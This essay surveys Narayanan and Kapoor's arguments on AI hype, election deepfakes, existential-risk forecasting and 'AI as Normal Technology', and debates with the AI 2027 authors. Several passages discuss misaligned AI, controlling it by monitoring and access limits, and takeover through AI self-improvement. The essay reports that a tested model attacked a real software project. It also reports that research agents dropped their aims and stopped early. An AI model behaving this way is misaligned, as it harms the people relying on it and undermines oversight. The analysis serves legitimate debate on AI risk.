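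Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that AI can reduce employment without layoffs. They cite Federal Reserve economists who found that employment of software engineers is still growing, but about 3 percentage points a year more slowly than it would have without AI. After three years, that would leave roughly 9 percent fewer jobs than otherwise, even if nobody had been fired. The essay's forecast is also hard to refute. Narayanan and Kapoor say that when AI takes over a decision, the valuable human decisions move "upward" to something harder. That may keep happening, but the GitHub figures cannot show that it will, because they come from a period when the models were worse at those decisions.

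### Election deepfakes

Their record on political deepfakes is stronger. Before the 2024 elections, they predicted that AI would not bring a flood of effective misinformation, because it makes false content cheaper to produce but no cheaper to distribute. They tested this prediction in *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, published in December 2024 by the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. They examined every case in *Wired* magazine's database of AI use in that year's elections worldwide, judged whether the maker meant to deceive, and estimated what similar content would have cost without AI.

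In 39 of the 78 cases they found no intent to deceive. Journalists in Venezuela, for example, used AI-generated presenters to avoid reprisals from the government. The other 39 would have cost at most a few hundred dollars each to imitate with actors or ordinary editing. One editor in India reversed the meaning of a speech by the opposition politician Rahul Gandhi by cutting the word "not". In the United States, a fact-checking project recorded seven times as many of these "cheap fakes" as AI fakes.

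In the most notorious American case, a robocall used a clone of President Biden's voice to ask people not to vote in the New Hampshire primary. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that an impersonator could have recorded it. PolitiFact's *Not the AI election* reports that the man who made it needed 20 minutes and one dollar. AI therefore saved some money and trouble, but nobody repeated the trick on that scale. The security expert Bruce Schneier told PolitiFact that AI had not driven two of the biggest false stories of the campaign's last weeks, about immigrants eating pets and about hurricane relief.

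The study measures what people made and what it would have cost, so it is weak evidence of the effect on voters. The sample is also small and includes only the cases that somebody noticed. Daniel Schiff, who studies political deepfakes, told PolitiFact that they seemed quite effective at stirring up partisan hostility, which a fake can do without fooling anyone. *Generative Propaganda* (2025) offers a different explanation of why deceptive fakes were rare. It found that political consultants and influencers tried to limit legal and reputational risk by making their use of AI obvious or by using it to flatter their own side. If that is right, the restraint depends on laws and norms that could weaken. The argument about distribution is also weaker for a campaign that can afford advertising, since it can buy an audience.

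### Why institutions buy bad AI

Narayanan and Kapoor conclude from the deepfakes that the demand for misinformation matters more than the supply. People seek out and share what fits their views, even when the fake is crude. In the last part of the book, they also explain the market for AI snake oil by demand. Companies exaggerate, researchers want striking results and journalists want clicks, but the products sell because broken AI appeals to broken institutions. An overworked hiring department or an underfunded school has a job it cannot do properly, and a vendor offers to do it cheaply. If regulators shut down one vendor, the hiring department still has too many applications to read and will look for another vendor.

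Narayanan and Kapoor urge people inside institutions to organise against harmful tools at work and in their communities, and they recommend other ways of making decisions, such as partial lotteries. They support antitrust enforcement and stronger regulation, and they warn against regulatory capture, in which regulators who lack money or good information depend on the companies they oversee.

### Critics from the left

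The New Republic praises the book's technical explanations but argues that Narayanan and Kapoor are wrong to focus on whether a tool works. It says a political analysis would begin with who controls the tool and for what purpose.

The review's main evidence is the book's history of AI, which leaves out most of the military's role. The US Navy paid for the first Perceptron machine in 1958, and the CIA used it between 1960 and 1964 to identify military targets. The book does not mention the RAND Corporation, the military think tank that employed and connected many of the field's pioneers. It mentions DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, only for funding the early internet, though DARPA also paid to set up major AI laboratories at American universities. The reviewer thinks this military involvement explains why AI research keeps returning to surveillance, prediction and social control.

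The omission is real. The linguist Emily Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, also writes that military and intelligence contracts paid for most early AI research, and that the first wave of funding shrank after two official reports found the results disappointing. This history fits the cycle of hype and disappointment that Narayanan and Kapoor describe, but their account leaves out the funders' own aims. It doesn't change the evidence on whether a particular product works.

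The New Republic's argument about institutions is more damaging. Police forces, border agencies and armies are often well funded, and in the reviewer's view they buy AI because it helps them do what they were set up to do. A biased risk score can serve such a buyer by making its existing practices look objective, so showing the buyer that the score is inaccurate will not give it a reason to stop using it. The book's own example of a health insurer supports this point, because the insurer saves money whenever its software underestimates how long a patient needs care.

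Still, exposing errors can matter even when the buyer does not care about them. The Dutch prime minister and cabinet resigned in 2021 after an automated system falsely accused about 30,000 parents of welfare fraud. Regulation and workplace organising also put pressure on an institution without needing to persuade its leaders first. The reviewer calls these proposals vague, somewhat fairly, but ends with questions about who should own and fund AI rather than a worked-out alternative.

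The reviewer also accuses Narayanan and Kapoor of naivety, quoting a remark from early in the book that people who object to AI in hiring can "simply choose not to apply" for jobs where employers use it. The remark would deserve the reviewer's scorn as advice to someone who needs work. But Narayanan and Kapoor's worry about many employers sharing one flawed product, and their call for collective action, would make little sense if they thought people could just opt out.

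In *Refusing "Normal Technology"*, the education technology writer Audrey Watters (2026) objects to Narayanan and Kapoor calling AI a normal technology in 2025, after writing about snake oil in 2024, and asks what changed. Watters does not believe that AI has started to work as advertised, and suggests that people may have become used to the deception. Watters also associates the word "normal" with the old story that technology inevitably moves towards progress, and argues that this story protects engineers and their employers from political scrutiny.

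Part of the answer is that Narayanan and Kapoor used "snake oil" for particular products, above all in predictive AI, while "normal" is their claim about how AI as a whole will spread. They also do not treat the outcome as inevitable, since in their June 2026 essay they rely on people choosing to keep humans accountable. Watters has a better case about the word "normal" itself, because readers who know only the newsletter's new name could easily take it as reassurance.

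Boulter is more sympathetic and finds the book largely balanced. He compares "AI" to what the linguist Uwe Pörksen called plastic words, terms that sound scientific and can mean almost anything. Bender also attacks the term, which she traces to a 1950s grant proposal that used one name for a mixed set of projects. Narayanan and Kapoor keep the term and sort AI into types, but Bender declines to define it, arguing that the technologies it covers are separate systems, each built for its own purpose. That is true of a chess program and a face recognition system, but it describes current chatbots poorly, since a single model can translate, write code and describe a photograph.

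Boulter himself objects that Narayanan and Kapoor never ask whether AI discourages, especially in young people, the slow, critical thinking needed to deal with the problems it causes. He gives no evidence that it does, but the book's main test, whether a product does what its seller promises, doesn't cover this question. A chatbot that never made a mistake would pass that test, and students might rely on it even more.

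## Existential risk and the replies from AI safety researchers

In chapter 5 of *AI Snake Oil*, Narayanan and Kapoor discuss existential risk, the danger that AI wipes out humanity or permanently takes away its control over its future. They accept AGI as a "serious long-term possibility", but doubt that it will arrive suddenly or overpower people. The journalist Timothy B. Lee quotes the chapter at length in Understanding AI's *Six principles for thinking about AI risk* (2024) and calls it his favourite case for scepticism. Collins recommends Narayanan and Kapoor to anyone who wants a credible critique of the superintelligence threat, but finds these arguments weaker than the rest of the book and notes that the two have developed them a lot since.

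### The ladder of generality

Narayanan and Kapoor describe progress toward AGI as a ladder, while people who expect a sudden takeover often picture AGI as a threshold. Each rung of the ladder reduces the work needed to get a computer to do something new. The earliest computing devices did one job, such as tabulating census results, and a new job required a new machine. With general-purpose computers, a new job required only new software. With machine learning, developers could assemble data and choose a suitable learning algorithm instead of writing the software for each task. With pretrained language models such as GPT-4, users just describe the task in plain English.

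Narayanan and Kapoor say that "we're not very high up on the ladder yet", but also that they do not know how many rungs remain or whether any current innovation will lead to the next one. These claims are hard to reconcile, because Narayanan and Kapoor cannot be sure that many rungs remain if they do not know the number.

The usual reason to expect a jump is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI, which then does the same. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that programmers have automated their own work for decades. Compilers, for example, translate readable code into the ones and zeros a machine runs. Lee adds that by the time AGI arrives, AI development may be so automated that AGI has little left to speed up. But programmers who use compilers still decide what to build and which ideas to try, so the history of programming tools is a poor guide to what would happen if AI took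 over those decisions too.

Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that, past a certain point, AI will have to learn from long periods of real interaction. Most human knowledge is tacit, meaning that nobody has written it down or could, and much of the most valuable knowledge comes from experiments on people, from drug trials to tax policy. Self-driving cars seemed close in the late 2010s, but then progressed slowly because they had to encounter rare situations on real streets.

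A common argument about rogue AI compares humans to chimpanzees, which are at the mercy of a more intelligent species. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that prehistoric humans could shape their surroundings only slightly better than animals could, and that people owe their power mainly to technology. AI adds to that power, so they see no reason to think that AI acting alone will be more capable than "people acting with the help of AI". Their answer assumes that the people under threat have AI about as good as the AI that threatens them, and that they can trust it. The UK AI Security Institute reported in October 2026 that a model in one of its tests had attacked a real software project. AI acting on its own can therefore already cause trouble, although the incident did not pit AI against people with equally good AI.

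### Estimating the risk

Narayanan and Kapoor give little weight to surveys in which AI researchers estimate the chance of extinction. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (July 2024), they point out that many people enter the field because they believe AI can change the world. Those who answer a survey may also differ from those who ignore it. Averaging the answers does not help if most respondents share a bias and none has good evidence.

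The essay examines three ways to justify a probability to a sceptic. One is to use a set of similar past cases, which forecasters call a reference class. An insurer, for example, estimates a driver's risk from the records of similar drivers. For extinction by AI, people have tried animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people. None of these helps to estimate whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. The blogger titotal makes a similar point in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* about counting the deaths AI has caused so far. The count would probably imply a very low risk, but it would describe today's AI, not the technology people fear.

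A forecaster can also deduce a probability from a reliable model of the process. Astronomers can estimate how often large asteroids hit Earth by extrapolating from thousands of observed small impacts, and physics gives a rough idea of how large an impact would darken the skies and destroy agriculture. Nobody has such a model for the future technology and politics that AI risk depends on. Some researchers estimate how much computing AGI would need by assuming that it matches the human brain, but even a correct estimate would not show whether people could control AGI.

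That leaves personal judgment, which varies widely. The essay's main evidence is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of late 2022, in which participants spent months trying to persuade one another, but few changed their minds. The median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3 percent. The median among "superforecasters", who are experts in forecasting, was 0.38 percent. A quarter of the AI experts said 12 percent or more, and a quarter of the superforecasters gave figures near zero.

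Narayanan and Kapoor argue that track records cannot settle which forecasters are right, because exaggerating rare dangers barely lowers a forecaster's score. They imagine two forecasters who answer different sets of questions, with true probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1. One always gives the true probability. The other does the same but never goes below 1 percent. The logarithmic score of a forecast is the logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. The first forecaster's average score is higher by only about ε²/4 per question, where ε is the lowest probability the second will give, or 0.000025 when ε is 0.01. Scores vary so much more than this by chance that Narayanan and Kapoor calculate it would take around a hundred million forecasts to be 95 percent sure of detecting the difference.

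The number is so large partly because the two forecasters answer different questions. If they answered the same ones, most of the luck would cancel out and about 100,000 would be enough. If every question were about an event with a true probability below 1 percent, about 1,000 would be enough. Larger exaggerations show up even sooner. Someone who gives a 1 percent chance to each of 300 independent events should be 95 percent confident that at least one will happen, so if the real chances are one in a million, the error will soon be obvious. The reference class problem is harder, because nobody can show that skill at predicting other rare events carries over to predicting extinction by AI.

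### Less precaution or more

Unreliable estimates do not by themselves justify taking fewer precautions. Someone who thinks the risk is equally likely to be zero or 10 percent should treat it as 5 percent when deciding what to do. Narayanan and Kapoor also claim that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk, but that is also a forecast with no reference class. In a comment on AI Snake Oil, Aryeh Englander noted that uncertainty means the risk could also be high, and asked whether policies should work well in that case too.

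Their better argument, about legitimacy, is that a democratic state should not limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject, so whoever wants restrictions has to justify the risk estimates behind them. They also warn against multiplying a tiny probability by an enormous loss. With billions of lives at stake, even a 1 percent risk could seem to justify stopping AI development, and the calculation obscures how little anyone knows about that estimate. They recommend policies that do some good even if the risk is negligible.

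This is a good reason to demand more evidence before adopting burdensome restrictions. It is a less convincing reason to treat unrestricted development as neutral, because people who never agreed to bear a risk from AI also have a claim to the state's protection. Another reader of the July 2024 essay raised a practical problem for both sides. A government choosing a policy needs to know how much that policy would change the risk, which it cannot work out from a single probability of doom.

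Replies from forecasters and AI safety commentators were sharper. Doom Debates' *P(Doom) Estimates Shouldn't Inform Policy??* (2024), a podcast episode, accused Narayanan and Kapoor of misunderstanding the basics of Bayesian reasoning, which treats probabilities as degrees of belief. But Narayanan and Kapoor accept that people can sensibly give probabilities to unique events, and object to governments relying on estimates of existential risk from AI. Hickman (2024), who works for the forecasting site Metaculus, defended using such forecasts in policy in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. Hickman argued that numbers make people accountable, since others can check who predicts AI progress well. Narayanan and Kapoor agree with this argument for forecasts of AI's abilities and economic effects, which can be proved wrong within a few years.

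### From the book to "AI as Normal Technology"

In the book, Narayanan and Kapoor argued mainly about how AI's abilities would grow. Their April 2025 essay, *AI as Normal Technology*, puts more weight on the slow steps between a new method and its widespread use, which they had already stressed in December 2024. Each step can only happen so fast, so they expect the transformation to take decades. They present this as the median outcome, without giving probabilities. They also advise people to treat AI as a tool and keep control of it.

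A month later, *AGI is not a milestone* distinguished capability from power. Capability is what a system can do when given a task, while power is its ability to change the world, which depends on what people let it do. However capable a system is, it cannot replace a medical researcher if society refuses to let it experiment on patients. Narayanan and Kapoor expected the arrival of AGI to have no equivalent of the first atomic explosion, which proved that the bomb worked and soon changed world politics. The book had treated AGI as a distant rung on the ladder, and they now thought people would recognise it only in hindsight.

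The distinction builds on "AI safety is not a model property", a March 2024 essay in which Narayanan and Kapoor compared building a model that nobody can misuse to building a computer that nobody can use for bad things. For example, a model asked to write a polite email about an unpaid invoice cannot easily tell whether the sender is a supplier or a thief who is phishing, which means using fake messages to steal passwords. To judge, it would need a lot of private information about the user, which attackers could then try to steal. Email filters and browser warnings work better against phishing because they act where the attack happens.

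The comparison works well for misuse but less well for misalignment, in which a model pursues goals its developers did not intend, because the danger then comes partly from the model itself. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that people can control a misaligned system by auditing it, monitoring it and limiting what it can access. In their September 2025 guide to the essay "AI as Normal Technology", they wrote that such control "doesn't even seem particularly hard".

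### The AI 2027 authors

The best-known critic of the 2025 essay is the AI Futures Project, whose scenario *AI 2027*, published the same month, describes AI taking over AI research and soon far surpassing people. Its reply, *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), addresses the essay and not the book. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* argues that the most eager users set the pace of adoption, while Narayanan and Kapoor had drawn evidence from cautious institutions such as courts and hospitals. In one study, 76 percent of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, mostly without waiting for a hospital to buy anything. More importantly, the reply argues, AI companies can use their own new models at once, so if AI speeds up their research, slow adoption elsewhere will not hold it back.

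They also question the speed limits on learning. A teenager learns to drive in a few months, so the decades that self-driving cars needed may reflect inefficient learning methods that better AI could replace. Narayanan had defended the limits in *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a debate with the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra in Asterisk. He said that AI can learn to handle unusual cases but will often have to do so by doing real tasks inside real organisations. Cotra asked whether skills learned where data is plentiful might transfer to places where it is scarce. Much of the dispute depends on that question, which the history of self-driving cars cannot settle.

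One disagreement can be tested. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained human teams using simple software at forecasting geopolitical events, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. AI Futures Project sees no reason for the limit to lie at the human level, since better methods and more talented people have repeatedly raised it. Narayanan and Kapoor replied that their comparison also lets people improve by using AI as a tool. They think vast amounts of calculation help little in forecasting, unlike in chess.

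The AI 2027 authors accept that audits and monitoring will help control AI while it is roughly as capable as people. They compare a hostile superintelligence to a foreign intelligence service. An organisation facing such an enemy needs good passwords, but it also has to know whether its own staff are loyal. The comparison explains why they care so much about alignment, but it is persuasive only if AI becomes that capable before people find better ways to supervise it.

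The AI 2027 team objects most strongly to the category of "speculative" risk. Narayanan and Kapoor use the term for risks that further research might show to be zero, and they include catastrophic misalignment but not nuclear war. The AI 2027 team replies that forecasters disagree widely about nuclear war too. On Metaculus, a quarter of estimates for a nuclear war before 2050 are at or below 16 percent and a quarter are at or above 40 percent. The team also recalls that in early 2020 some people dismissed the possibility of a Covid pandemic because predicting one required unproven assumptions. That example counts against ignoring speculative risks, which Narayanan and Kapoor do not propose. They want governments to reduce the uncertainty and prepare society to withstand harm. In 2026, oliviahelens's *AI is Not Normal Technology* repeated many of these objections with another year of evidence.

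In November 2025 the two camps published a joint statement in Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. They agreed that AI will be a normal technology until the arrival of "strong AGI", which they defined as AI that can do virtually everything the best people can, faster and more cheaply. Narayanan and Kapoor accepted that their view will have failed if anyone develops and deploys strong AGI within the next decade. Three of the *AI 2027* authors gave median dates of 2030, 2033 and 2035 for its development. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least another 50 years.

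In the statement, they also moved closer to AI safety researchers on alignment. Their book had called research on aligning a hypothetical superintelligence "inherently limited", because nobody could test it until such AI existed. They now agreed that alignment was unsolved for current systems and that research on aligning both current and future ones was important. Both sides said that people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned and give none autonomous control of critical systems. The two sides still disagree about whether other controls would work on AI much more capable than people.

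### Defences against specific threats

Narayanan and Kapoor propose protecting the things that an attacker would need or target, rather than restricting AI. Scientists can already make dangerous viruses in laboratories, so better laboratory security and rules on the necessary components would reduce the risk whether or not AI is involved. They also note that hackers have long had automated tools for finding flaws in software. Defenders used the same tools, usually before releasing the software, and security improved on balance.

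The journalist Derek Thompson accepted Narayanan and Kapoor's account of AI's slow effect on jobs but not their view of its dangers, which he thought could emerge without warning even to developers. In their May 2026 reply, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, they conceded that slow adoption offers no protection against misuse, because a criminal can start using AI at once even if a company may need years to reorganise around it. Safety from misuse therefore depends on whether a new ability helps attackers or defenders more.

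Narayanan and Kapoor call a government intervention "extraordinary" to the extent that it acts before anyone has demonstrated harm, restricts people not directly responsible for the harm, or bypasses the normal democratic process. They contrast AI with nuclear weapons. Inspectors can monitor the enriched uranium that the weapons require, but the methods for building AI are widely known and rivals catch up within months. To stop dangerous abilities from spreading, governments would have to license models and restrict those anyone can download, and one cheaper training method could still defeat the effort. They also note that the United States once restricted the export of encryption software, which later became the basis of online banking.

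Narayanan and Kapoor prefer resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and recover. For computer security, that means paying people to report flaws and helping schools, hospitals and power grids test their systems. For biology, it means screening orders for synthetic materials and tracking access to dangerous ones. These measures are mostly meant to prevent attacks, so they also rely on a few points of control, though ones further from the AI companies.

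The essay is less confident than the book that defenders will have the advantage over attackers. In slides on the 2025 essay, Narayanan had said of the world's preparation for catastrophic risks, "We have work to do but we're on track." By May 2026 he and Kapoor thought that AI might upset the balance between attackers and defenders, and that poorly defended hospitals and power grids were at real risk. They accepted that testing models before release could give defenders time to prepare. They also admitted that resilience requires many public bodies to work together, which the American government does badly. This is a serious weakness in their proposal, because if a defence programme is never funded, delaying a model's release by a few months may protect people more.

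### AI that does AI research

Narayanan and Kapoor have changed most in how they approach AI self-improvement. In the book, they presented it as part of a long history of automation. In September 2025, they said it was not central to their disagreement with AI 2027, because limits outside the technology would remain, but they admitted that they were more likely to be wrong if AI achieved it. In 2026, they began to test how close AI was to achieving it.

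*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* (August 2026) describes two trials. In each, the team gave an AI agent the central question of an unpublished paper, six days, and thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The papers' original authors reviewed the results and rejected both. The agents had proposed some impressive ideas but dropped them after tests on poor or artificial data, and they gave up their most ambitious aims within the first day. When their own automated reviews found problems, they added caveats and carried on. Both stopped with more than half of their budget for AI use unspent.

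Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew they were reading AI-written work. They may also have preferred their own approach to the question. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that their public position could influence the work, and recruited co-authors who did not all share it. Some of the failures, such as stopping early, look easier to fix than poor judgment about which ideas deserve more effort.

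What the result means for explosive progress depends on how much of the research AI can take over. Narayanan and Kapoor invoke Amdahl's law, a rule from computing. If AI makes a share s of the work k times as fast and the rest stays the same, the whole becomes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − s) + s/k).

Under Amdahl's law, if AI does 80 percent of the work a hundred times as fast, research as a whole speeds up less than fivefold, but at 99 percent it speeds up about fiftyfold. The law therefore supports Narayanan and Kapoor's argument only while a substantial part of the work stays slow, and AI 2027 predicts that this part will disappear.

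In November 2026, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan announced a research organisation, STABL, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, and put measuring AI self-improvement first on its agenda. They take the prospect of self-improvement seriously and expect AI's abilities to keep growing quickly, though they see a "growing chasm" between tasks with checkable answers and open-ended ones. They still think that people and organisations will set the pace of social change.

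Narayanan and Kapoor place themselves between those who expect superintelligence to overcome every obstacle and those who want to protect existing institutions from disruption. In medicine, they agree that clinical trials will delay the benefits of AI-designed drugs, but they want to ask how trials could become faster. They expect society to have time to adapt because its institutions change slowly, so the forecast is harder to rely on for safety when they are now working to speed up some of those institutions.
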